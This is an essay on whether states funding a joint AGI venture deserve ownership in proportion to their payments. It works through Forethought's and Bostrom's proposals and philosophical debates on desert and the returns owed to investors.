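# Should states own a joint AI venture in proportion to what they pay?

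## What a joint AI venture is and how shares follow payment

A joint AI venture is a project to develop advanced AI that several states fund and oversee together. Proponents usually cite CERN, the physics laboratory that European states run jointly, or Intelsat, the organization through which governments jointly owned communications satellites. Most of them have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can do nearly all the economically useful work that people do, and do it more cheaply. Such a venture has a clear appeal for middle-sized countries. In June 2026 the United States cut off foreign access to Anthropic's strongest models. It later lifted the ban, but Winter-Levy and colleagues (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, take the episode as a reminder of how much other governments' access depends on Washington. They report that some analysts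 think middle-sized countries should pool their resources and together build frontier models, the most capable of the day.

No joint state project was publicly known to be training such models in late 2026. The closest was the European Future AI Initiative, which seven states and the European Commission announced on December 2 in Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). It has a little over one billion euros to start with, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. By contrast, Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* estimates that a full-sized European project would cost 30 to 35 billion over three years. Elsewhere, governments have worked together more on controlling AI than on building it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reports that the leaders of 21 countries and the Commission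 want mandatory testing and perhaps an international oversight body.

States that build something together have to decide how much of it each one owns. A share is a fraction of ownership, and it can carry three rights: a claim on any profit the venture makes, a vote on decisions such as which company does the work or when to release a model, and use of the finished system, either by running it or by buying access on good terms. In an ordinary company, shares usually carry profit and votes but not use (a shareholder in an airline still buys a ticket). A treaty can combine the three however its signatories like, so "the Netherlands owns 5%" is unclear unless it specifies whether the 5% applies to profit, votes, use or some combination of them.

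The simplest way to set the percentages is to let ownership follow payment. Write c_i for what state i puts in, and Σc for the sum of everybody's contributions. The contribution rule then gives state i the share

s_i = c_i / Σc

Suppose state A pays 60 billion dollars, B pays 30 billion and C pays 10 billion. The total is 100 billion, so their shares are 60%, 30% and 10%. A percentage point costs every state the same amount, in this case one billion dollars, and a state that pays nothing gets no share.

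Each state's share depends on how much it pays relative to the others. If all three states double their payments, their shares stay the same. If only C doubles its payment, the total rises to 110 billion and C's share rises to 18.2%, while A's falls to 54.5% and B's to 27.3%, even though neither has withdrawn any money. Investors call this dilution. A state therefore can't calculate its share from its own payment alone. It also has to know what the others have paid and what they will pay next year.

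The formula also doesn't define what a share includes. A's 60% share might carry 60% of the profit but only one of three votes, in which case profit would be proportional to payment but voting power would not.

### Forethought's proposal

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from the research organization Forethought, gives a worked-out set of numbers and includes a plain-English draft treaty. Forethought calls it work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong, so the exact percentages matter less than how Forethought arrives at them.

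The venture would have nine founding members. Five are the countries of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which Forethought picks because the world's chip supply depends on them. Other governments, including China, and very large companies could buy in later. Taiwan also has chip factories but would not be a founder, because its presence might keep China out. The venture would own the models and all other intellectual property, so members would hold a stake in the venture but would not directly own any model.

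The United States would get 52% of the equity, meaning ownership of the venture. The eight other founders would get 15% between them. Forethought doesn't say how they would divide it, but equal parts would come to just under 1.9% each. The venture would sell another 23% in stages to later members, including companies, to finance successive training runs. The last 10% would be reserved shares, which are set aside for states that did not pay for them.

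To qualify for reserved shares, a state must be "in good standing", which means it has not tried to train very large models without the venture's permission or launched cyberattacks or other aggression against members. The draft sets the training threshold at 10^27 arithmetic operations and lets the venture change it. Half of the reserved 10% is split equally among qualifying states and half by population. If 190 states qualified, each would get about 0.026% of the venture from the equal half. A country with 3% of the qualifying population would get another 0.15% from the population half. Forethought supports reserving these shares mainly because outsiders who gain from the arrangement have less reason to steal models or race against it. It adds in passing that sharing is also fairer.

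The reserved shares seem to carry fewer rights than the paid ones. Under the draft treaty, states in good standing that have not joined receive a fraction of the profits and may buy access to some models, but the treaty lists influence over decisions only as a benefit of membership. Companies that buy equity similarly receive profits but no vote.

Votes otherwise follow equity, so the United States can pass any ordinary decision alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or what limits to put on its goals, need two thirds of the votes. The United States and the eight other founders together hold 67%, just enough to pass one without anyone else. But the outcome depends on which shares are counted. If companies bought the whole 23% and their voteless shares were left out of the total, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%, and could pass a major decision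 alone. Forethought's summary guards against this by also requiring two thirds of the founders to agree, but the draft treaty omits that condition.

Forethought has the founders "invest in proportion to their equity", so money and ownership stand in the same ratio between founders, as they do under the contribution rule. But under the contribution rule, each state's share is calculated from what it pays, whereas here the negotiators fix the shares first and each founder's payment is calculated from its share. The accounts of a state that owns 52% could look the same either way, but its payment explains its ownership only under the contribution rule.

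Forethought explains the American majority by feasibility: the United States already dominates AI, and the likely alternative to a joint project is one that it runs alone. In a footnote to the newsletter edition, *An international project to develop AGI*, Forethought concedes that the split underrepresents most of humanity but defends it as perhaps the best deal on offer, assuming that the project cannot do without the United States and that the United States would not settle for less influence. This defense is a judgment about bargaining, not a claim that the United States deserves 52% because of something it is or did. Nor can it be a claim of entitlement under a rule or contract, because nobody has signed anything yet.

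The other founders' bargaining power doesn't come mainly from money either. According to Forethought, they could threaten to withhold chips or the machines that make them, to supply China instead, or to forbid their citizens to work on American projects. Their money would still help, and Forethought gives cost-sharing as one reason for the United States to join. It thinks this reason matters more if American leaders see AI as comparable in scale to electricity, and less if they expect AI to start improving itself very quickly, because they would then accept far larger costs.

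### What the United States would pay

Because of the reserved shares, ownership is not exactly proportional to payment. States in good standing get the reserved 10% free, so the buyers of the other 90% must provide all the money. If every purchased share costs the same, the United States pays 52/90 of the total, or 57.8%, for 52% of the equity.

| Holder | Share of equity | Share of the money |
|---|---|---|
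| United States | 52% | 57.8% |
| Eight other founders | 15% | 16.7% |
| Later buyers | 23% | 25.6% |
| States in good standing | 10% | 0% |

Every payer gets nine tenths of the share the contribution rule would give it, so the payers' shares are still proportional to what they paid. In general, if a venture reserves a fraction r of its equity, a payer's share is (1 − r) × c_i / Σc. The contribution rule is the case where r is zero.

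Forethought expects the largest training run to cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade if trends hold. At that price, the United States would pay 578 billion dollars for a stake that would cost it 520 billion under the strict rule. The extra 58 billion is its part of the price of the reserved shares. Its burden would be heavier in the early years, because the founders pay for everything until the later buyers buy in, and the United States provides 52/67 of the founders' money, or about 78%.

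All this assumes a single share price, but shares sold in stages usually become more expensive if the project goes well. If later buyers paid twice the founders' price, the United States would put in only 46% of the money for the same 52% of the equity. At the break-even point, where later buyers pay about 43% more than the founders, the United States puts in exactly 52% of the money, and the later buyers' higher price covers everything it would otherwise pay towards the reserved shares. Price differences matter more under the draft treaty because it ties votes to equity but profit to investment. At a single price, the payers' relative claims to profit and to votes match. If later buyers paid double, the United States would have 52% of the equity for voting purposes but 46% of the profit that goes to investors.

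A bigger problem is that the draft treaty has no method for valuing contributions in kind, and the contribution rule cannot work without one. Members may contribute money, "in-kind services or products", or both. Contributions in kind are anything other than cash, such as chips, computing time, buildings, electricity or staff. In the example of A, B and C, suppose C delivers a shipment of chips instead of its 10 billion dollars. If the partners value the chips at what C spent on making them, say 10 billion dollars, C owns 10% as before. If they value the same chips at a market price of 20 billion dollars, C owns 18.2%, and A and B own smaller shares than before.

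Forethought comes closest to a valuation in a footnote, where it suggests that Taiwan might get equity "at a reduced rate" in return for providing chip factories. If Taiwan paid 8 billion dollars for shares that cost everyone else 10 billion, the partners would in effect be valuing its help at 2 billion. Forethought doesn't give a figure for the discount or a way to work one out.

### Bostrom's Open Global Investment model

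States could also come to own advanced AI by buying shares in the companies that develop it. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes that one or more companies develop AGI under government regulation and sell their shares as widely as possible. Buyers could include private individuals anywhere, foreign governments, even those of the host country's rivals, and sovereign wealth funds, the investment funds that some states have built up from oil revenue or trade surpluses. Bostrom suggests capping any single country's share at perhaps 20%. The states would be shareholders in somebody else's company and need not oversee it together, so this is not a joint AI venture in the sense above. Bostrom describes the proposal as "basically the status quo" with some improvements, and says he is not strongly convinced that it is the right answer.

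In Bostrom's model, a shareholder's portion of the votes can differ greatly from their portion of the profit. In his illustration all shares pay profit, but a Class A share has one vote, a Class B share ten and a Class C share a thousand. Anyone in the world might buy Class A, while the other classes could be open only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, with Class C going to founders and other key parties. If there were 98 Class A shares, one Class B share and one Class C share, the owner of the Class C share would collect 1% of the profit and cast about 90% of the votes. If all three shareholders had paid the same price per share, the contribution rule would match the split of profits exactly but not the split of votes.

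When a company first sells shares at a single price, the holdings bought in that sale follow the contribution rule. Later holdings may not, because a fund that buys from an earlier shareholder pays that shareholder, and the company receives nothing. A state could therefore come to own a tenth of an AI developer without having put any money into developing AI.

Bostrom defends the model by arguing that laws protecting property are old and fairly sturdy, that powerful people who own shares will want to defend them, and that the arrangement could start soon. He grants that people in poor countries would each have very little influence, but asks what realistic alternative would give them more. Like Forethought's arguments, these are about stability and what the powerful will accept. A government could find all of them convincing without believing that any shareholder deserves its shares.

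## The argument from desert, step by step

A defender of the contribution rule can also argue on moral grounds that the states that pay for a joint AI venture deserve to own it in proportion to what they paid. In philosophy, desert links a deserver, the thing deserved, and a desert base, which is the feature or act that makes the deserver deserve it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* puts this as a formula, "S deserves M in virtue of B". For example, a student deserves a high grade for writing a good paper. In the venture, S is a state, M is a share of ownership, and B is the state's contribution.

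Much of this thinking goes back to the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who added that a desert base must be a fact about the deserver. An older entry, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* (2002), illustrates this condition with a star, whose age of two billion years does not make you deserve anything.

An entitlement is a claim that a rule, contract or law grants. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* distinguishes entitlement from desert with a story about a rich grandfather. One of his grandchildren is rich and vicious and never showed him respect, while the other is poor and was always caring. If the grandfather leaves everything to the vicious grandchild, he is legally entitled to the fortune, but it seems wrong to say he deserves it. The caring grandchild may deserve some of the money but is not entitled to any.

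In the same way, a treaty that gives the Netherlands 5% of a venture entitles it to 5%, whether or not it deserves that much. Negotiators still writing the treaty can't yet appeal to such an entitlement, but they can appeal to desert.

### Aristotle's rule for a common fund

The idea that people should receive in proportion to what they pay goes back at least to Aristotle. In Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he argues that a just distribution gives people portions in the same ratio as their merit, so someone with twice another's merit should receive twice as much. He applies this to money in the following chapter, where he says that people dividing a common fund should take out sums in the same ratio as they put in.

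The contribution rule follows from this if we also assume that the payers own the whole venture between them. Aristotle's rule alone doesn't establish that they should, because the payers' shares can stand in the same ratio as their payments even if the members reserve some shares for others, as in Forethought's plan.

Aristotle's formula also leaves open what the shares should be proportional to. He observes that everyone wants distribution according to merit, but democrats define merit as free citizenship, oligarchs as wealth or noble birth, and aristocrats as excellence. Someone could accept the formula and still want to divide an AI venture by population instead of payment.

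Aristotle himself limited the version of the argument that measures contribution in money. In discussing who should rule a city, he grants that if people had come together only for the sake of wealth, it would be unjust for someone who put in one mina (a sum of Greek money) out of a hundred to receive as much as the person who put in the other 99. But he thinks that a city exists for the sake of a good life, and that those who contribute most to that should have a larger part in the city, even if others are richer. Anyone who cites Aristotle for the contribution rule therefore has to show that a joint AI venture is more like a business partnership than a city. Its profits make it look like a partnership, but deciding when to release a powerful model looks more like government.

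Many people seem to find proportional reward fair. Equity theory, which the psychologist J. Stacy Adams developed in the 1960s, predicts that people are content with an exchange when the ratio of what they get to what they put in matches other people's, and uneasy when it doesn't. The philosopher Thomas Hurka writes in *Desert: Individualistic and Holistic* that studies of popular opinion find stronger support for economic desert than for any competing idea about distribution. This evidence is only loosely relevant to a joint AI venture, though. A typical question in these studies is whether people who work hard deserve to earn more than people who don't, and someone could agree with that and still doubt that a state deserves part of an AI model for contributing money.

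### The five premises

Written out in full, the argument needs five premises. The brackets give the later sections that test each one.

1. The state chose to fund the venture. (*Can a state deserve, and was the money rightly its own?*)
2. Its funding helped produce the result. (*Does supplying money make a state deserve part of the result?*)
3. Helping to produce a result is a desert base. (*Does supplying money make a state deserve part of the result?*)
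4. What a state deserves is proportional to its contribution. (*Putting a value on cash, chips and data centers*; *Putting a value on researchers and know-how*; *Why the rule favors rich states and sovereign wealth funds*)
5. The fitting thing for it to deserve is ownership. (*What a contribution earns: repayment, profit, votes or use*)

Therefore each state deserves ownership in proportion to its contribution.

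The argument needs the premise about choice because many philosophers think we can deserve things only for what we are responsible for. If an occupying army emptied a country's treasury and spent the money on chips, the country would have contributed without choosing to.

The argument makes a factual claim, that a state's money helped the venture, and a moral claim, that a state deserves something for helping. A critic could agree that the venture would have had no data center without Japan's money and still deny that Japan deserves anything beyond repayment.

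Proportionality is a further step, because contributors might all deserve something without those who gave more deserving more. It also requires a way to measure contributions, and a larger contribution may not produce a larger result. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a thought experiment by Michael Boylan about two puzzle makers. One receives a puzzle that is 80% complete and finishes it, while the other starts from nothing, completes 80% and never finishes. People commonly give the credit to the one who finished, who did a quarter as much work. A state that pays for the last, successful training run is in a similar position to the finisher, and it isn't obvious that it deserves more than the states that paid for the buildings.

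The premise about ownership depends on another of Feinberg's points, that what someone deserves has to suit the desert base. In one of his examples, a researcher who perfects a serum that prevents a disease might deserve gratitude. Hurka similarly argues that virtue makes people deserve happiness, while economic contributions make them deserve income. By that standard, a claim to profit fits a financial contribution fairly well, but a claim to votes needs more of an argument.

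Even if all five premises are true, other considerations can outweigh the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's older entry distinguishes between having some claim of desert to a thing and deserving it all things considered, and concedes that nobody has a clear method for weighing one desert base against another. So a state could deserve 10% for what it pays, and the members could still be right to give it 9% because poorer countries need the other 1%.

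The argument also affects when a venture should hand out shares. On the standard view, people deserve things only for what they have already done or been, although some philosophers dispute this. When states sign a treaty, none of them has contributed yet, so on this view none of them deserves a share. The treaty can only promise that states will receive shares as they come to deserve them. Under Forethought's proposal, negotiators instead fix the founders' shares before anyone has paid.

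### A failed venture and a refused pledge

Suppose C pays 10 billion dollars into a venture that spends all the money and never produces a working model. The treaty presumably entitles C to a tenth of whatever is left, such as used chips. But C's money didn't help produce any result, so according to the argument from desert, C deserves nothing. Similar cases suggest that this verdict isn't strange. A student who works for weeks on a paper that turns out terrible probably doesn't deserve an A. Hurka thinks that someone who puts great effort into counting blades of grass deserves no income for it, because the work contributes nothing to anyone. A defender who feels that C deserves something would have to choose another desert base, such as the risk C took, and explain why taking a risk deserves ownership rather than just gratitude.

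A failed contribution is harder to handle when the venture as a whole succeeds. Suppose A pays for a first training run, which fails and teaches the engineers nothing, and B pays the same amount for a second, which works. Under the contribution rule, each owns 50%. Under the argument from desert, B seems to deserve everything, since only B's money helped. If the contributions are in cash, the members can easily avoid this problem by pooling them, so that A and B each pay for half of both runs. Pooling works less well for contributions in kind. If C's chips sit in a warehouse because they turn out not to suit the model, they have contributed nothing, however much they cost.

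Now suppose the venture works, but a fourth state, D, is kept out. D's parliament votes to contribute 10 billion dollars, and the members refuse the money because they have enough and don't want to dilute their shares. D owns nothing under the contribution rule. It also deserves no share under the argument from desert, because its money never helped.

Two cases from sport show what D might still complain about. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a racing driver who is far ahead when debris on the track makes him crash just before the finish line. The rules don't entitle him to the win, but one could reasonably think he deserved it, because he had driven better than everyone else for nearly the whole race. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an athlete who trains for years for a competition that the organizers cancel at the last minute. She deserved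 a chance to compete, even though no rule gave her one, but it would be odd to say she deserved the medal. D is more like the athlete, since it was ready to contribute but hadn't yet done so. It therefore doesn't deserve a share, though it might deserve a chance to pay.

The argument from desert has a real weakness, because the members' payments don't justify the choice of members. If C and D offered the same sum and the members took only C's money because C was an ally, then by this argument C deserves 10% and D deserves nothing. In Forethought's plan, the founders are included because they belong to an intelligence alliance or matter to the chip supply. A defender of the final shares therefore has to defend the choice of members as well.

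### Can desert depend on what other states do?

Basing percentage shares on desert raises a more general problem. When C doubled its payment from 10 to 20 billion dollars in the earlier example, A's share fell from 60% to 54.5%. If A deserved its 60% at the start, and that desert rests on a fact about A, then A should still deserve 60%, because it has done nothing differently. By the same reasoning, B still deserves 30%. With C's new 18.2%, the three would together deserve 108.2% of the venture.

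The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argued in 2000 that problems of this sort rule out desert as a foundation for economic justice. As Donoso explains in *Liberal Retributive Justice*, Scheffler holds that desert is individualistic, meaning it depends only on facts about the person. This suits punishment, because a court can consider what a thief did without considering how much everyone else owns. But economic shares depend on other people in several ways, which Greenblum traces to the philosopher John Rawls in *Distributive and Retributive Desert in Rawls*. What one person can produce depends on what others contribute, the value of a person's abilities depends on how many others have them and who wants them, and one person's share affects what is available for the rest.

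A joint AI venture fits this description well. If a training run costs 100 billion dollars, A's 60 billion buys nothing useful unless others pay too. A shipment of chips is worth more when few states can supply them. Every percentage point C gains comes out of someone else's share.

Hurka replies that desert can be comparative. He thinks even punishment is partly comparative. If courts execute black murderers and spare white ones who are just as guilty, the pattern is unjust even if each executed murderer deserved to die. He thinks economic desert is entirely comparative. Suppose someone makes the same contribution in a poor economy and in a rich one, and earns far more in the rich one. If pay is proportional to contribution within each economy, and people are equally happy in both, Hurka sees no reason to say that either wage is closer to what the person deserves. Punishment is different,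 because a legal system that executed car thieves would be unjust even if it scaled all its other penalties to match.

He finds the same attitude in professional sport. Players accept a stable salary structure until one star gets a large raise. Then the other stars demand raises too, arguing that they contribute as much.

If Hurka is right, A deserved twice as much as B and six times as much as C, not 60% as such. Once C has doubled its payment, A deserves three times as much as C, and the extra 8.2% disappears. This seems to me a good answer to the arithmetic, and it means Scheffler's objection doesn't refute the premise about proportionality.

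The reply also weakens the payers' case, because under a comparative principle they have no complaint when all their shares shrink in the same proportion. If the members put 10% of the venture into a trust that belongs to no state, A, B and C fall to 54%, 27% and 9%, and the ratios between them stay the same. The payers can object under the principle if the 10% goes to states that contributed nothing, but Hurka allows that other principles, such as need, may count against what desert recommends. His own theory also doesn't quite yield the contribution rule, because it multiplies contribution by effort, which for him includes everything burdensome or unpleasant about the work. Two states that pay the same sum could therefore deserve different shares if paying is harder for one of them.

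Other critics of Scheffler focused on punishment. Donoso reports Matt Matravers's view that the right punishment for an offender depends on what a just system as a whole would set. This view makes punishment resemble economic distribution, but only by treating punishment as a matter of entitlement rather than desert, so it doesn't help show that states deserve their shares.

Scheffler (2003), in *Distributive Justice and Economic Desert*, argues that a theory of justice can do without economic desert and still give weight to effort and contribution. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon similarly thinks that apparent claims of economic desert are either mistaken or really other claims of justice. Several arguments for paying contributors more don't rely on desert.

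### Promises, incentives and feasibility

One such argument is that the members promised the shares. If a treaty offers A 60% for 60 billion dollars, the other members owe A 60% once it has paid. But a promise supports whatever split the treaty contains. If the treaty had offered equal thirds, A would be entitled to a third after paying the same 60 billion. In a passage that Greenblum quotes, Rawls makes the general point that people who do what a just scheme offers to reward have a claim to the reward, but that this claim is irrelevant to how the scheme should be designed.

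Another argument is that states won't pay unless they get shares. Rawls thinks unequal shares serve partly to attract people to where society most needs them. The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick described a view on which saying that someone deserves a reward for a service means only that rewarding them will encourage such services in future.

The incentive argument supports only the smallest share that will draw the money. Suppose shares carry profit and nothing else, and the venture's future profits are worth V today. A state will pay c_i if its part of the profits, plus any other benefits it gets only by joining (w_i), at least matches its payment plus the net gain it could have made by spending the money elsewhere (o_i). Its smallest acceptable share is therefore

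s_min = (c_i + o_i − w_i) / V

In this example, V is 200 billion dollars, and A has a profitable alternative while B and C badly want access to the model. The amounts below are invented and are in billions of dollars.

| State | Payment | Net gain elsewhere | Other benefits of joining | Smallest share | Contribution rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 40 | 0 | 50% | 60% |
| B | 30 | 0 | 20 | 5% | 30% |
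| C | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0% | 10% |

The smallest shares add up to 55%, and they aren't proportional to payment. The incentive argument doesn't justify giving the other 45% to the payers. If none of the three had an alternative or any other benefit to consider, their smallest shares would be 30%, 15% and 5%. These would be proportional to payment, but would still add up to only half of the venture.

The last argument is that no other deal is feasible, which is roughly how Forethought defends a 52% share for the United States. In the example, any split is feasible if it gives A at least 50% and B at least 5%. The proportional split meets this condition, but so does a split that reserves 45% for states that paid nothing. In practice the range may be narrower, because governments hold out for more than their minimum. It may also exclude the proportional split. If A could gain 80 billion elsewhere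 instead of 40 billion, it would need 70% to join, and the proportional split would give it only 60%.

Basing shares on feasibility can also reward states for the harm they could do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who threatens to murder a dozen hostages unless he gets half an hour of television time. Giving him the time might be the best thing to do, but he wouldn't deserve it. A state that won a large share by threatening to send its chips to a rival would be in much the same position. If the rival later stopped buying chips, the case for that share would disappear, even though the state's contribution to the venture hadn't changed.

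## Does supplying money make a state deserve part of the result?

The second premise of the argument from desert is that a state's funding helped produce the result. This is usually easy to accept when a venture succeeds, because training a frontier model takes chips, buildings and a great deal of electricity, all of which cost money. The premise doesn't require the paying states to be the only contributors, and they never are. Models also learn from published science and people's data, and developers mostly don't pay for either.

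The third premise, that helping to produce a result is a basis for deserving part of it, is more contentious when the help is money. An engineer who spends a year repairing the training code has contributed a year of work. A state that transfers 10 billion dollars has contributed too, but transferring 20 billion would have taken no more work. Economists and philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about whether private investors deserve their returns, and most of the arguments also apply to states.

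### Owning chips and producing with them

The philosopher David Schweickart thinks that investors, simply as investors, produce nothing. In a passage from his book *After Capitalism*, reproduced in *Neoclassical Shenanigans* (2012), he follows Marx in describing capital as the result of past labor. Other people built the machine that makes a worker more productive and grew the food she buys with her wages. On this view, only human labor and nonhuman nature produce anything. The machine's owner merely permits others to use it, and Schweickart argues that giving permission is not a productive activity. The chips in a warehouse will do the same calculations whether their owner lends them or somebody steals them.

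The economist Joan Robinson made much the same point when she remarked that even if capital is productive, "owning capital is not a productive activity". The writer Matt Bruenig quotes her in *Desert and Capitalism Again* and adds that a person in a coma or a sovereign wealth fund can receive income from capital.

One reply is that investors also decide how their resources are used. In a 1982 exchange in The New York Review of Books, the economist P. T. Bauer wrote that deploying resources is productive, not owning them. The economist Amartya Sen answered that this still doesn't explain why someone who owns more productive resources counts as more productive. Bauer's argument supports the claim of a state that decides what its money will build, but offers little support to one that hands over cash and lets the venture's managers deploy it.

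Another reply distinguishes things that would exist anyway from things that exist because of their owner. Fiorito and Vatiero's *On John Bates Clark's "Naive Productivity Ethics." A Note* describes how the economist Thomas Nixon Carver drew this line in 1901. He argued that land would exist without landlords but capital would not exist without capitalists, so in a sense the service of capital is the capitalists' service. By his test, a country that lets the venture cool its computers with river water has only given permission, while a country that orders a new chip factory, and goes without a railway to pay for it, has created something. Schweickart could say that the builders made the factory, but it is hard to deny that the state helped, because they built a factory and not a railway on its decision.

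Most people seem to think that investors deserve something, though less than workers. Schneider, Valero and Weber (2026), in *On the relative deservingness of capital and labor*, had participants earn $1.20 by dragging sliders on a screen for six minutes. They then paired each "worker" with an "investor". The worker could contribute to a joint project by moving more sliders, and the investor by putting in some of the money they had earned. One unit of contribution was either two minutes of work or the 40 cents that two minutes of work had paid. A broadly representative sample of 803 Americans then divided the proceeds. About 64% of them gave more to workers on average, but the gap was small, with workers getting 52% and investors 48%. In a Swiss version, 70% favored workers and the gap was 11.2 percentage points.

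This somewhat supports the third premise, because the people dividing the money could have given investors nothing. But the investors in the experiment had earned all their money by doing the same work as the workers, while a state's money usually comes from taxes or natural resources.

### Waiting

Many defenders of investors have looked for something investors do beyond owning things. In the nineteenth century, the economist Nassau Senior pointed to abstinence, which Alfred Marshall later preferred to call waiting. As *Neoclassical parables* explains, both thought that investors put off consumption and need payment for the time until the investment matures. One could turn this into a claim about desert: people who go without something for the sake of a project deserve a reward. A state that funds an AI venture does wait in this sense, because it could have spent the money on hospitals this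 year and may not see a working model for several years.

The usual objection is that rich investors give up very little by waiting. *Neoclassical parables* gives the example of Rockefeller, Morgan and Carnegie, whose incomes let them consume conspicuously no matter how much they invested. *A Policy of No Interest?* repeats Marx's joke that anyone who wants to see abstinence should walk through a factory slum in Manchester.

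In *Giving Capitalists Their Due*, the philosopher Stephen Kershnar (2005) defends investors' profits but doubts that waiting has any value in itself, since it isn't clear why it matters when a person enjoys something. A government that locks 10 billion dollars in a vault for five years waits as long as one that invests the money, but nobody owes the first government anything for waiting.

The philosopher Joseph Heath has a better version of the argument, which *A Policy of No Interest?* sets out and then criticizes. Heath imagines that everybody's work adds goods to a common pool. Someone who puts in more than she takes out lets the rest of the community build up capital. Heath thinks she should be allowed to withdraw the value of the investment she made possible later, not just the amount she put in. On this version, she deserves a return for what her waiting achieved rather than for the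 waiting itself.

One reply in *A Policy of No Interest?* is that returns don't track saving. The paper borrows a simple model from the philosopher John Broome, in which a million workers grow corn and the only capital is corn. Capitalists start with 750,000 tons, use 250,000 as seed and pay out 500,000 in wages. The harvest is a million tons, so their profit is 250,000. If they eat all of this profit, they will make the same profit next year. If they save half of it, they will have more corn to compete for the same workers, so wages will rise and the capitalists' profit as a class will fall to 125,000 tons.

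The other reply is that Heath's argument is circular, because investors can put in more than other people only because they already receive profits. If a government department supplied all the capital from taxes, nobody would call the taxes its reward for supplying capital. A joint AI venture is almost exactly this case, since governments supply the capital but their taxpayers go without the money.

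Even if a state deserves something for waiting, that doesn't support the contribution rule. Suppose B pays 10 billion dollars in 2027, C pays 10 billion in 2030, and the model is ready in 2031. B has waited four years and C only one, so B should deserve about four times as much, but the rule gives them equal shares. The members could fix this by adding interest to early payments. At 10% a year, B's payment would count as 14.6 billion and C's as 11 billion. The shares would then depend on the interest rate as well as what each state paid.

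### Bearing risk

The states that fund a venture might lose all the money they put in, so perhaps they deserve a reward for taking that risk. Bruenig argues against this with an example. Two people buy the same amount of equally risky assets, and a third keeps his money under a mattress. One investor makes $1,000, the other loses $100, and the third person breaks even. If people deserved rewards for bearing risk, the two investors should have received the same amount, and both should have done better than the third person. Bruenig's critics answered that risk means unequal results. He agrees, and concludes that paying people for risk is incompatible with any theory of desert.

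This conclusion seems too strong. A defender could say that both investors deserved a fair gamble and got one. The problem also mostly disappears inside a single venture, because members who pay the same amount at the same time win or lose together. It returns when we compare ventures, because a state that backed a failed rival project gets nothing, though it may have taken the same risk.

Kershnar's objection is harder to answer. He observes that people who play the lottery or invest in gold mines with little sign of gold take extreme risks, yet seem to deserve little for it. When a bold investor does seem to deserve something, he thinks it is for helping other people by taking the risk, not for the risk itself.

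Suppose states B and C each pay 10 billion dollars, but an ally has promised to refund C if the venture fails. C bears no risk, although its money buys as many chips as B's. If states deserved shares only for bearing risk, C would deserve nothing. The contribution rule gives B and C equal shares, so its defenders can't be relying on risk to justify it.

### Judging well where to invest

The philosopher N. Scott Arnold gave a different argument in *Why Profits Are Deserved* (1987). According to Brown's summary in *Are profits deserved?* (1992), opportunities for profit arise when people are using resources badly. An entrepreneur who notices this and moves the resources to a better use makes a profit, and one who misjudges the situation makes a loss. According to Kershnar, Arnold thinks that a market's essential goal is to distribute scarce resources efficiently, and that what people deserve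 within the market depends on the rules that best achieve this. Letting entrepreneurs keep their profits gives them a reason to produce efficiently, puts more resources in the hands of those who have used them well, and shows competitors what works.

A state could have this kind of judgment. Suppose every government is funding university researchers, but A's officials conclude that the main shortage is of data centers. If A builds them and the officials turn out to be right, A has done more than give permission.

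But many investors exercise little judgment. Brown objects that modern corporations send income away from the people inside the firm who make the decisions and to stockholders, who contribute almost nothing as entrepreneurs. *A Policy of No Interest?* remarks that handing one's wealth to a fund manager takes no great wisdom. Bruenig gives the example of a blind trust, whose owner doesn't know what the manager has bought.

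Kershnar replies that an owner who hires managers still delegates to them and approves what they do, at least at some level. This reply is more convincing the more control the owner has. It is plausible for the United States in Forethought's proposal, since the United States could pass any ordinary decision alone. It is much less plausible for the companies that buy equity without a vote, because they have judged only whether to buy.

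Kershnar also objects that Arnold justifies profits by the good effects of letting people keep them, whereas desert depends on what people have already done. Arnold replies that what people deserve within an institution can depend on future effects if the institution has a forward-looking purpose. That may work for an established market, but it makes his argument very close to the argument from incentives. It also can't help negotiators much while they are still deciding what their institution is for.

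Good judgment also doesn't increase with the size of the payment. If A and C both spot the shortage of data centers, and A pays 60 billion dollars while C can only afford 10 billion, they have judged equally well. If C noticed first and persuaded A, C judged better. Arnold's ground might justify a reward for C, but it wouldn't justify giving A six times as much.

### Adding to the general welfare

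Kershnar rejects waiting and risk as reasons why investors deserve their profits, and argues that they deserve them because they contribute to the general welfare. Entrepreneurs make profits by finding cheaper ways to produce and distribute things. Buyers can then get the same or better goods for less, and since people generally prefer what is good for them, their lives go better. Larger improvements tend to bring larger profits, so profit roughly corresponds to how much an investor has helped.

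Kershnar supports this with a comparison to wages. One worker digs for 10 hours with a backhoe and another digs for 50 hours with a shovel, and the one with the backhoe gets ten times as much done. He thinks it doesn't seem undeserved for that worker to earn considerably more. The example supports the view that what people deserve depends on their contribution rather than their effort, but it doesn't settle what investors deserve. If a third person owns the backhoe and rents it out, we still need to know how much of the extra digging is the owner's contribution.

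The philosopher John Christman objected that profits depend on how much consumers want a product and on how close the nearest competitor is, and the producer contributes neither. Strong competition also benefits consumers while reducing profits. Kershnar answers with an example from baseball. A starting player is worth more to his team if his backup is bad, even though he doesn't provide the bad backup. Similarly, consumer demand and weak competitors are circumstances that affect how much a producer helps people, but they aren't part of the help. Kershnar adds that every theory of desert has to allow for some luck, because nobody deserves the ability to make an effort.

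This ground is more convincing than the others, since waiting, risk and judgment seem to matter mainly when something good comes of them. But it requires profit to be a fair guide to benefit, and Kershnar claims only that it generally is. His ideal market has no externalities (effects on people outside the transaction), whereas advanced AI could have enormous ones. A model that helps criminals or puts millions of people out of work might still be very profitable. A venture might also do the most good by refusing to release a dangerous model, and earn nothing from doing so.

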